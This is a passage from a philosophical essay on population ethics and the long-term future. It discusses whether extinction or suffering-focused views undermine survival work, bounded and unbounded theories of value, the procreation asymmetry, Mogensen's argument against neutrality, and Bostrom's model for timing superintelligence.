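Knutsson reaches a similar conclusion without adding up suffering. He compares two people who drive a little too fast and put pedestrians at slightly greater risk. One is rushing an injured passenger to hospital to save them from chronic pain, which seems right. The other only wants to make someone's pleasure more intense, which seems wrong. Knutsson argues that settling space to create happy people is like the second case, because it exposes some beings to extreme suffering, without their consent, for a benefit that relieves nothing bad. The victims also wouldn't be the people who stood to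 gain, since good and bad futures would contain different individuals. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

This argument works better against creating vast populations than against stopping a pandemic. Stopping a pandemic would save billions of people from dying, so it looks more like the drive to hospital. Knutsson responds that there is something selfish about a group protecting itself when this puts later generations in greater danger. But saving almost any young person's life also makes further generations possible, so the same objection would apply to much of ordinary medicine.

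### Why not promote extinction?

If extinction would prevent awful futures, critics can ask why people who hold this standard don't try to cause it. Knutsson answers that involuntary extinction would be a mass death, and he thinks we should respond to it as we would to any other. His argument about speeding drivers can't justify causing extinction either, because it excuses only a small added risk to bystanders.

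Gloor says that downside-focused people should not increase the risk of extinction. His main reason is cooperation with people who have other values. Almost everyone wants humanity to continue, if only for the sake of their families, and he thinks we should give weight to what others care about even when we are sure of our own view. People who want AI developers to guard against the worst outcomes also need allies, and they would lose them by threatening everyone's survival. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* lists the field's narrow associations with particular ethical views and its perceived tension with other ethical aims as difficulties. Appealing to mutual benefit is weak because the future victims can't take part in the bargain. Gloor partly avoids this problem by also appealing to Kantian ethics, which doesn't make respect for others depend on what they can offer in return.

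Moral uncertainty is another reason for restraint, because someone who might be wrong about the value of happy lives should hesitate to do something irreversible. But weighing moral views by how much is at stake under each could weaken this reason, since a view on which the future is catastrophically bad could outweigh a more plausible one on which it is fairly good.

The argument from option value is weaker still. The idea is that our descendants will know more than we do and can decide not to settle space if it turns out to be too dangerous. Gloor objects that this helps only if wise and compassionate people are in control, who would avoid most awful futures anyway. The danger comes mainly from futures in which such people have lost control or never had it. He grants the argument some force, since later generations might discover, for example, that there is far more suffering elsewhere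 for them to relieve than we now suppose.

Even someone who cares only about preventing suffering has a reason not to try to cause extinction, because the attempt could easily fail. The survivors would probably rebuild, and if Gloor is right that their civilisation would be more dangerous than ours, the attempt would have killed enormous numbers of people and made an awful future more likely.

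## Whether value has a ceiling

Whether a future counts as good enough can depend on whether the billionth galaxy of happy lives adds as much value as the first. On the linear view it does, so an ideal society that stopped at the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. How well the galaxies are used also matters, so a civilisation that settled 70% of those within reach would achieve half of the attainable value only if it used them, on average, at least 71% as well as anyone could.

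Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if it counts few of the likely futures as close to the best, and "easygoing" if it counts many. The linear view is fussy because each region of space adds its own value, so doing well in one galaxy can't make up for wasting another. If value has a ceiling, a civilisation that wasted most of its resources could still come close to the best by using a few of them well. And if one modest, happy society were already near the ceiling, survival would be most of what mattered.

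### Reasons to believe in a ceiling

In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, MacAskill compared a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia 20 times the size. On the linear view, the gamble is worth twice as much as the guarantee (0.1 × 20 = 2). MacAskill thinks there is something wrong with choosing the gamble. The linear view favors risking utopia on such unlikely outcomes, which he regards as the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. He also thinks that views on which value diminishes have serious problems.

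His gamble involves an ordinary probability. With tiny probabilities, the linear view becomes fanatical, meaning it ranks a minute chance of an enormous gain above the certainty of something very good. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard this is to avoid. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

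A person can accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, or refuse one however much larger the next prize is, which they call timidity. The only alternative is to give up transitivity. For someone who maximises expected value, timidity amounts to a ceiling on value. Suppose N happy years are worth N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1. The ticket's expected value then rises through the sixth swap, which offers a million years with a probability of 0.994, so the person refuses the seventh.

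The St Petersburg game raises another problem for views without a ceiling. It gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite and the game is better than any prize it can give. Someone who has just played would therefore give up their winnings to play again, no matter how much they had won. If value can't exceed 1,024 units, the game is worth only 11 and the problem disappears. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar problem arises for every reckless view, even one that doesn't use expected value.

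The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out in the symposium that the axioms of expected utility theory require utility to be bounded if we extend them in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. Forethought's scale defines value by gambles, so value on that scale would be bounded too. But the axioms then require value to have a floor as well as a ceiling, and a floor is much harder to defend.

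Value might also have a ceiling if variety matters. Another participant, Davidmanheim, suggested that if many nearly identical lives are worth less than the same number of very different ones, a limited number of people might achieve most of the possible value. A rule that 10¹² people would be great but any more would add nothing seemed to Tyler John "a really weird thing to have written in the stars". Seth Herd asked who would be worth less than the others if total value were not a simple sum.

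A ceiling also leads to extreme caution. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the ceiling. One coin toss gives either 10¹⁰ happy years or an hour of misery. A second gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. With the ceiling, the first toss is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happiness.

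People who only want to avoid fanaticism could instead ignore very small probabilities. But if they ignore everything below 0.00001, they may still give up any guaranteed good for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough, and that is hardly less fanatical. This approach also wouldn't help with MacAskill's example, because nobody proposes ignoring a 10% chance.

### How gains shrink near the ceiling

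The simplest bounded view adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a curve that flattens out:

V = f(W)

where W is total wellbeing and f always rises but never passes a fixed limit. Forethought gives the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, as an example of such a curve. It is almost a straight line when W is small and approaches 1 when W is large. For illustration, let one common-sense utopia contain one unit of wellbeing.

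| Number of common-sense utopias | Value with a ceiling, tanh(W) | Value added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.004 |
| 20 | almost exactly 1 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

MacAskill's gamble is now worth 0.1 and the guarantee 0.762. Settling the other 10²² or so reachable stars would add less than a quarter of the best feasible future's value.

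The result depends on where the ceiling is. If it takes 10²² utopias to get three quarters of the way to the ceiling, a single one is again worth about 10⁻²² and the view is nearly linear in practice. If the ceiling is so low that today's world almost reaches it, the future can add little value and survival matters much less. Mogensen pointed out that value could level off and still allow futures many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill agreed that this was possible in principle, but he thinks people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, which suggest that a utopia within our solar system would already be more than halfway to it.

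### If the ceiling applies to the whole universe

The most natural bounded view caps the value of the universe as a whole, so what humanity can add depends on how much value exists elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, use "background population" for the lives that would exist whatever we chose. They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They calculate that the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, more than 99% of that life is beyond our influence.

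Even if value has a ceiling, each addition may be worth about as much as the last when humanity can add only a little to an enormous total, because a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Suppose the rest of the universe contains 153 times as much wellbeing as humanity could create, and that value approaches its ceiling the way W/(W + 1) approaches 1, where W is total wellbeing. If we use half of our resources perfectly and waste the rest, we achieve 50.2% of the value we could have added, compared with 50% if value is linear. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when the background population is large enough, many other views on which lives don't contribute independently to the value of the world also behave like simple sums. These include the view that average welfare is what matters.

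But a small share of the total doesn't guarantee this linear result. The tanh curve flattens so quickly that, with the same background, one common-sense utopia would provide 86% of the most that humanity could add. The linear result does hold if we are very unsure how much wellbeing the rest of the universe contains and whether happiness outweighs misery there. Our choices would then matter mainly if the total fell on the steep part of the curve, and each unit we added would be about as likely as the last to fall there.

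The effect of this kind of ceiling also depends on whether alien civilisations exist, a possibility Tarsney and Thomas call "entirely speculative". They cite Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, which would make all the animals in Earth's past negligible by comparison. If the rest of the universe is empty, humanity could therefore account for nearly all the value there will ever be, and a low ceiling would have its full effect. If there are many alien civilisations, this kind of ceiling favours the same standard as the linear view, which is achieving a large share of attainable value.

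A ceiling on the value of the whole universe also makes our priorities depend on events that have nothing to do with us. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could be trivial because wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies. A ceiling can lead to long-shot bets too. They imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life was just as good in the past. Its people can modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right, or only a few people if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. Helping the few could be better, because the world is far enough from its ceiling for anyone's gains to count only if the theory is true.

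One way to keep the background small is to count only the part of the universe that our actions can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives people with the same values different goals at different times. In their example, people care about the average welfare of everyone in their own future. Alice can create someone with a welfare of 0, who will die before Bob acts, or someone with a welfare of −1, who will live later. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

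If Alice creates the person at 0, Bob will create the one at 6, and the average from Alice's point of view will be 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will do better by creating the three at 5, and the average will be 3.5. So Alice chooses the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

### If the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes

A difference-making view puts the ceiling on how much value humanity adds to the universe, regardless of how much exists elsewhere, which keeps the ceiling within reach. But such a view violates stochastic dominance, a principle that decision theorists widely accept, according to the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*. Under this principle, one option is at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and better if it is also more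 likely to reach some level.

For example, suppose a distant civilisation has an even chance of existing and adds 10 units of value if it does. We can carry out a steady plan that adds 2 units either way, or a backup plan that adds 12 units if the civilisation doesn't exist and nothing if it does.

| | Added if no one else exists | Added if they exist | Total if no one else exists | Total if they exist |
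|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Backup plan | 12 | 0 | 12 | 10 |

The backup plan guarantees a total of at least 10, while the steady plan has only an even chance of reaching 10. Both have an even chance of reaching 12. The backup plan is therefore at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. But if we apply the tanh curve to the difference we make, the steady plan scores 0.96 and the backup plan only 0.50. On this view, the steady plan is better because we are more certain to have added something, even though it is the worse prospect for the universe.

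*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that true benevolence is most fundamentally a desire for the world to be better. Someone who picks the steady plan seems to want something other than a better world.

Some versions of the view might avoid the problem. *Better difference-making views* suggests sorting each option's outcomes before comparing them. If we sort the totals from worst to best, we compare 2 with 10 and 12 with 12, and the backup plan wins. But most of the fixes it proposes let the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, and they could favour risky bets even more strongly than maximising expected value does.

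Whether a ceiling on humanity's own contribution favours survival depends on how the view treats suffering. If future civilisation contained only good things, one happy star system would be worth 0.76 and almost any future in which humanity flourished at all would be mostly-great, so preventing extinction would be the main task. But large civilisations are likely to also contain some bad things.

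### If good and bad have separate limits

A view can apply the curve to the good and the bad separately and then combine the results. MacAskill and finm (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, write this as f(g) + h(b), where g is the amount of good and b the amount of bad. If the two count equally, we can use

V = tanh(g) − tanh(b)

Suppose a civilisation settles all 10²² reachable stars, with a common-sense utopia at every star but one, and the last is as bad as the others are good. The good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad system subtracts 0.76, so the future is worth 0.24, well short of mostly-great. A single utopia that never left its own star would be worth about three times as much. With ten bad systems out of 10²², the future would be worth practically nothing.

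In a world with $400 trillion of wealth, one part in 10²² spent on bad things would be about four millionths of a cent. The view makes it easy to create enough good but almost impossible to avoid creating too much bad, so Forethought counts it as fussy. If many groups end up dividing space among themselves, one cruel group with a single star system could spoil the result for everyone.

Forethought regards separate limits on good and bad as the more natural form of bounded view. OscarD, commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, finds them quite implausible, partly because it is unclear whether to sort moments, whole lives or entire galaxies into good and bad. If we sort whole lives, a happy life with one painful afternoon counts as good. If we sort moments, the afternoon counts as bad, and a large enough population of happy people will have enough such afternoons to rule out a mostly-great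 future.

This kind of view gives little support to survival work by itself, because a spacefaring civilisation with even a trace of misery may be worth hardly more than extinction. It favours preventing suffering, even if suffering matters no more than happiness.

### If good and bad offset each other

A view can instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve:

V = tanh(g − b)

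The civilisation with one bad system is now worth almost exactly 1, which makes this the most easygoing of the bounded views. But if 51% of star systems were utopias and 49% were as bad as the utopias were good, the utopias would outnumber the bad systems by 2 × 10²⁰, more than enough to reach the ceiling. This future would count as near-best even though it contained nearly 5 × 10²¹ miserable star systems.

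Forethought's main objection is that a tiny change can greatly alter a future's value. If good and bad balance exactly across millions of galaxies, the future is worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one more common-sense utopia around a single star raises it to 0.76. It is strange that such a small addition to a vast civilisation could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. An exact balance is very unlikely, so this would rarely affect a real decision. The 51–49 future is a greater worry because it doesn't require an exact balance.

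OscarD proposed a view that avoids tipping. It multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that flattens out, so extra people add less and less. If average welfare is negative, the function is linear instead, so extra misery always makes things worse. Adding a happy galaxy to countless others barely changes the average or the population. If happy people have a welfare of 1 and miserable people −1, the 51–49 civilisation has an average of 0.02 and is worth only about 0.02. A very large civilisation must be at least three quarters happy to be mostly-great.

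MacAskill replied that this was a version of a view philosophers already knew, and agreed that it avoids tipping, but he listed three other problems. First, the view has to be about the difference humanity makes, or it will be linear in practice. Tarsney and Thomas prove a result of this kind for views that multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. Second, the view makes the value of helping one group depend on people whom the help doesn't affect. Third, it probably implies that near-term extinction would be very good in expectation, because large-scale misery would count without limit while happiness would not. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of why he favours a simple total.

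Valuing a future by subtracting the bad from the good favours survival work if surviving civilisations are likely to contain more good than bad. Otherwise, it can make survival look harmful, especially if there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

### Whether there is also a floor

A floor would stop the worst futures from dominating every decision, but it also means that extra suffering barely lowers the value of a world that is already terrible. Suppose good and bad have separate limits and a future contains ten star systems of misery and nothing good. Its value is already about −1. Adding a trillion more such systems would lower its value by less than 0.00000001, so on this view a thousandth of one happy star system would be enough to outweigh them.

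If good and bad offset each other, the same future would justify reckless gambles. A coin toss could decide whether we add a trillion more miserable systems or ten happy ones. The first result would leave the value at about −1 and the second would raise it to 0, so the gamble would look like a large improvement.

Forethought argues against a floor on how bad a future can be by describing a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose this future is coming, and a new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before the infernotopia begins or make the infernotopia ten times as large. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of making things worse is below 10%, which Forethought finds at least fairly plausible.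 If value instead has a floor and follows the tanh curve, and the infernotopia is as bad as common-sense utopia is good, we should accept a chance of up to 76%. If the original future contained three such solar systems, we should accept up to 99.5%. Beckstead and Thomas are also especially sceptical of floors, since additional years of a bad life don't seem to become any less bad.

Removing the floor creates a different problem. Common-sense utopia is already near the ceiling, so even the best feasible future is worth only about 1. If each infernotopia is as bad as each utopia is good, a future with an infernotopia around every reachable star is worth about −10²². Let p be the chance of that future if humanity survives, and suppose every other surviving future is as good as possible. The expected value of survival is then

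(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10²²

which is negative if p is more than about 1 in 10²². Nobody could justify confidence that the risk is so low. If it were one in a billion, survival would have an expected value of about −10¹³.

A view with a ceiling and no floor therefore tends to favour extinction over survival, and makes preventing awful futures overwhelmingly important. Extinction might still make things worse if aliens would settle our part of the universe if we went extinct, and were even more likely than us to fill it with suffering. Even if that isn't the case, downside-focused people would still have reasons not to promote extinction, such as respect for what others value.

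This result undermines one of the main reasons for adopting a ceiling. The ceiling was meant to stop tiny chances of enormous gains from determining every choice, but without a floor, every choice is determined by tiny chances of enormous losses. Someone who rejects both kinds of fanaticism needs a floor as well, and has to accept that further suffering in the worst worlds makes no difference to their value.

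### Which bounded views favour survival?

The next table shows what these views imply about four futures, assuming that any ceiling is low and applies to the difference humanity makes, and that a bad star system is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good.

| View | One utopia, nothing else | 10²² star systems, one of them bad | 10²² star systems, 49% of them bad | 10²² star systems, all bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
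| Linear | 10⁻²² | almost 1 | 0.02 | −1 |
| Separate limits on good and bad | 0.76 | 0.24 | about 0 | −1 |
| Limit on good only, counted separately | 0.76 | about 0 | −4.9 × 10²¹ | −10²² |
| Good minus bad, with a floor | 0.76 | almost 1 | almost 1 | −1 |
| Good minus bad, with no floor | 0.76 | almost 1 | almost 1 | −10²² |
| OscarD's proposal | 0.76 | almost 1 | 0.02 | −10²² |

All five bounded views count a single utopia as mostly-great, but survival becomes the priority only if futures with some suffering also score well and the worst futures don't outweigh them. Of these views, only the one that subtracts the bad from the good and sets a floor on value meets both conditions without requiring awful futures to be almost impossible. On this view, large civilisations end up close to 1 or −1, so survival has positive expected value if civilisations are more likely to contain more good than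 bad. Even then, turning a future of −1 into one of 1 is worth twice as much as preventing an extinction that would have ruled out a future of 1.

The worked example with a ceiling and a floor, in which the survival project ranked first, depended on a similar assumption. It gave thin survival a value of 0.7, which is reasonable if a fairly happy civilisation can offset its failures. With separate limits, a thin survival that included a few star systems of misery would be worth almost nothing, and the survival project would lose most of its appeal.

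Forethought concludes that the easygoing bounded views are unlikely to be right because they are a narrow slice of the possible ones. But the number of ways to build a bounded view is little guide to how plausible each one is. Someone who believes in a ceiling because common-sense utopia seems nearly as good as anything could be will probably also think that a little suffering couldn't make a vast, happy civilisation worthless, which gives them a reason to let good offset bad. The more serious difficulty is that the resulting view also accepts the 51–49 future, violates stochastic dominance unless it is repaired, and treats further suffering in a terrible world as almost irrelevant. All of these conflict with common sense too, so the intuition that supports a ceiling is much weaker support for the kind of ceiling that would make survival the priority.

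## Whether creating happy people makes the future better

A ceiling on the future's value limits how much another happy life can add. Some people think another happy life adds nothing, even when the world is nearly empty, because someone who never exists doesn't miss out on anything. If they are right, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss.

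*Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, sorts the main views into five groups. The table applies each to a large population of 100 billion people with modestly good lives (a welfare of 10) and a small population of 1 billion people with superb lives (a welfare of 90). A life with a welfare of 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| View | How it values a population | Large | Small | Better |
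|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Adds up everyone's welfare | 1,000 billion | 90 billion | Large |
| Average | Takes the average welfare | 10 | 90 | Small |
| Critical-level | Adds up how far each person is above or below a set level, here 20 | −1,000 billion | 70 billion | Small |
| Variable-value | Multiplies average welfare by a function of population that levels off | 9.9 | 45 | Small |
| Person-affecting | Counts effects on people who will exist anyway, and gives no credit for adding happy ones | 0 | 0 | Neither |

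(The function in the variable-value row is N/(N + 1), where N is the population in billions.)

On the total view, the loss from extinction includes all the happiness of everyone who would have lived. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) estimates the number of future lives at 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, and 10³⁶ if biological people settle the Milky Way. The people alive today are less than 0.01% of even the smaller number. On this view, a near-best future contains as much welfare as its resources allow, even if that means vast numbers of modest lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the extreme case the repugnant conclusion: for any population of wonderful lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better.

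Some people adopt the critical-level view to avoid this. On that view, a near-best future is full of lives far above the critical level, and extinction is an improvement if most later lives would fall below it. The view also favors long lives over short ones. With a critical level of 3, one life with a welfare of 10 is worth 7, but two lives with a welfare of 5 each are worth 4 in total.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen considers what this implies for beings with short or simple lives. Most wild animals probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so humanity's destruction of wildlife would no longer count against us. Mogensen also discusses economist Robin Hanson's imagined future economy of emulated human minds, which makes heavy use of copies that last minutes or hours. Lives that short could easily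 fall below the level too, however pleasant they were.

An uglier consequence of the critical level is that creating a few miserable people can be better than creating many mildly happy ones. If the level is 20, adding ten people with a welfare of −30 scores −500, while adding a hundred people with a welfare of 10 scores −1,000. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* argues that critical-level views can't avoid certain conclusions of this kind.

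The variable-value view behaves like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. How bad extinction would be therefore depends on whether so many people have already lived that adding more no longer matters. On this view, a near-best future needs a reasonably large population with very high average wellbeing.

### Why the average view can demand the whole universe

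On the average view, extinction matters only through its effect on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Adding n people with a welfare of w to N people who average a changes the average by

n × (w − a) ÷ (N + n)

If N is enormous, this is almost exactly n × (w − a) ÷ N, which amounts to a critical-level view with a as the level. Tarsney and Thomas found that a huge background population makes the average view behave like a simple sum in this way. If most of those background lives belong to animals that die young, a may be close to zero. Extinction would then be nearly as great a loss as on the total view, because almost any good human life would raise the average.

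It is natural to think that a small, happy society would be close to the best on the average view. OscarD suggested as much in the symposium that Tremlett hosted. MacAskill replied by imagining "Mr Utility Monster", a being whose welfare grows in proportion to the resources it receives. If it gains k units of welfare from each of R units of resources, and everyone else has a total welfare of W, the average is

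(W + k × R) ÷ N

Each extra unit of resources raises this by k/N, however many units the being already has. A near-best future would give almost everything in the reachable universe to this one being. A happy society around a single star would achieve about as tiny a share of the possible value as it would on the linear view.

Mogensen objected that people get less and less out of extra resources. MacAskill agreed this is true with today's technology, but replied that if welfare is proportional to the number of happy years someone lives, and future medicine can extend life indefinitely, more resources could keep adding years. Anyone who adopts the average view in the hope that survival will be enough therefore has to assume a limit to how well a single life can go.

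St Jules rejects the average view for a different reason. The view implies that if the average life is torture, adding tortured people improves the world as long as their lives are slightly less bad than average.

### If only future misery counts

Many people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it is bad to create miserable ones. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. St Jules holds this view and sums it up with the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". He is close to certain that creating someone is no benefit in itself. OscarD wondered how anyone could be so sure about such a difficult subject. St Jules, who doesn't believe in objective moral facts, answered that he was only describing what he expects to still believe after more reflection.

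On this view, extinction mainly harms the billions of people it would kill, while vastly more people could come later. St Jules therefore thinks it better to improve the lives of whoever comes later than to make sure that someone does. Suppose extinction would cost eight billion people 40 years of life each. If 10¹⁴ people are going to live after us, improving each of their lives by the equivalent of 28 happy hours is worth as much as preventing that extinction.

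If creating happy people does not make the future better, Project A in the three-project example, which lowers the risk of extinction, would lose nearly all its value. Project B, which makes a near-best future more likely and thin survival less likely, would keep only the value that comes from people being happier, not from there being more of them. Project C makes awful futures less likely, so it would lose nothing.

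MacAskill asked whether we can benefit later generations at all, since almost anything we do changes who they will be. Who exists depends on which couples meet and exactly when they conceive, and a policy large enough to shape the distant future will alter both. Suppose a bad treaty on space settlement leads to mediocre lives a thousand years from now. A better treaty would have led to happier lives, but for different people. Nobody living under the bad treaty can complain that it made their life worse, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

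On a narrow person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone in particular. On this view, improving the distant future does no more good than ensuring there is one, unless it prevents lives that are worse than not existing. MacAskill noted that aliens could be an exception, because our actions today don't affect which aliens will exist, so we could benefit them by leaving them our share of the universe.

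St Jules accepts that we probably do little or nothing for future individuals in this strict sense. But there is also a wide version of the view, on which it is better for Alice to exist than for Bob to if she would have the better life, even though neither would be worse off for not existing. This doesn't imply that it is better for one of them to exist than for neither to. So on the wide version, it is worthwhile to improve the lives of later generations, but we have no reason to ensure that they exist.

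### Mogensen's argument against neutrality

Mogensen thinks that treating new happy lives as neutral leads to absurd conclusions. He asks us to compare the four outcomes in the table, where each number is a person's welfare and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – | 3 |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 | 9 |
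| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – | 9 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – | 9 |

B looks clearly better than A because it has two people with decent lives instead of one person with a miserable life. But someone who thinks adding happy lives is neutral has trouble saying that B is better.

1. B and C have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, so they are equally good.
2. C and D contain the same people and the same total welfare, so a utilitarian should also count them as equally good.
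3. B and D must therefore be equally good.
4. D differs from A only in having one more happy person. If new happy lives are neutral, D is not better than A.
5. So B is not better than A either.

Mogensen says D is better than C, but this is a slip, since both total 9. The argument still works because it only requires D to be at least as good as C. Raising Person 3's welfare in D from 6 to 7 would make D better than C, as he intended, without affecting the fourth step.

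A more serious objection to the second step is that D contains a miserable person and C doesn't. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off will rank D below C. Making Person 3 far happier in D would satisfy most people with this concern, but not those who think no amount of happiness for one person can make up for another's misery. People with the strictest downside-focused views can therefore reject the argument.

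St Jules called the example "pretty compelling" evidence that there may be no single ranking of outcomes from best to worst. This doesn't trouble him much, because he thinks ethics is about what is better or worse for particular individuals and how to manage the trade-offs between them. He also accepts that how two outcomes rank can depend on which other outcomes are available.

Gloor denies that C and D can be compared without knowing who already exists. If everyone in them already exists, he thinks we should do what is best for those people. In his reply to Mogensen's version, he accepted that this favoured D. If we are choosing whom to create and nobody exists yet, he thinks either choice is defensible, C because it avoids misery and D because it contains more happiness. If we could also create nobody, he thinks C would become the worst of the three options, because no reasonable approach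 to population ethics would pick it.

He compares this to having children. Poor parents do nothing wrong by having a child they will have to raise in hardship, as long as they expect its life to be worth living. A millionaire who raised a child in the same hardship would be doing something wrong, because a much better option was available.

Mogensen answers replies of this kind by saying that nobody has to be choosing. A, B, C and D could be four ways the world might turn out by chance, and it would still make sense to ask which is best. St Jules said he might apply the same rules whether or not anyone was choosing. Both replies also create a problem for anyone who wants to set a standard for the future, because if the ranking of two futures depends on who already exists or on what else is possible, neither future has a fixed value on the scale from 0 to 1.

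We can keep some of the intuition, with fewer implausible implications, by holding that an additional happy life might make the world better even though no one has a duty to create it. Mogensen finds views like this much more plausible. On these views, the loss of future generations is still part of what makes extinction bad.

### Does the asymmetry make extinction desirable?

Critics have argued that anyone who accepts the asymmetry should welcome extinction. Some of the billions of people still to come will be miserable, and on this view their misery is a reason not to create them, while the happiness of the rest is not a reason to create anyone.

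Mogensen replies that the argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. People who accept the asymmetry already have reason to reject this assumption, as an example from the philosopher John Broome shows. Suppose Afryea exists alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Beom-seok with a welfare of 1 makes things no worse, because his life is worth living. It would be better if both had a welfare of 4, since the total would rise from 6 to 8 and they would be equal. So the world where both have 4 is no worse than the one where Afryea has 5 alone, even though she is worse off and the only other change, adding Beom-seok, is supposed to be neutral.

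Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because adding something neutral can cancel out something bad, so that the two combined don't make the world worse. Similar reasoning shows that adding one miserable life and one very happy life need not make the world worse. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore deny that a future with a few miserable people is worse than extinction.

Neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok again comes into existence with a welfare of 1. This is worse than a world where both have 5, and that world is no better than Afryea living alone with 5. So the change can't be an improvement, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok's life is worth living. Survival might have benefits that don't depend on creating happy people, such as benefits to people already alive, and neutrality could cancel those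 too. People who accept the asymmetry may then be unable to call extinction either better or worse than survival.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows for AI if only the interests of existing people count. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine.

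In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%. Valuing each year 3% less than the one before, with the original 1,400 years, lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%.

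These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. In a second model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk that everyone will die starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when it is still about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting would do about as much harm as good.

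Someone who cares mainly about later generations would wait much longer. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, and a successful launch would end that danger. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk from launching has fallen below 1%.

Bostrom also notes that x can stand for the fraction of people expected to die. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 97% of humanity. Most people would see a large difference, because in the second case 240 million people would survive and could rebuild.

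Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people don't want such decisions made this way, because existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. One commenter was confident that practically any elected politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived happily until they died. The same commenter argued that if earlier generations had decided this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

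Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also thinks governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Another commenter cited a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

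People can care much less about later generations than about themselves and still care whether those generations exist. Even a little concern changes the result. Suppose 10¹⁴ people would live after us if humanity survived, each for 70 years, with or without superintelligence. If each year of their lives counts 1% as much as a year of ours, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model falls from 97% to about 13%.

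## How to choose when unsure whether value has a ceiling

Views with a ceiling and views without one both lead to conclusions that are hard to accept, so a reasonable person might give some weight to each. One way to act on that uncertainty is to treat it like uncertainty about facts. We work out how good each option would be on each view, multiply by how likely we think that view is to be right, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Greaves and Ord call this the expected moral value approach in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*.

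The total only makes sense if the views share a unit. The axioms behind the scale from 0 to 1 settle how a view ranks gambles, but they leave its zero and its unit arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Moving a view's zero adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but changing its unit can.

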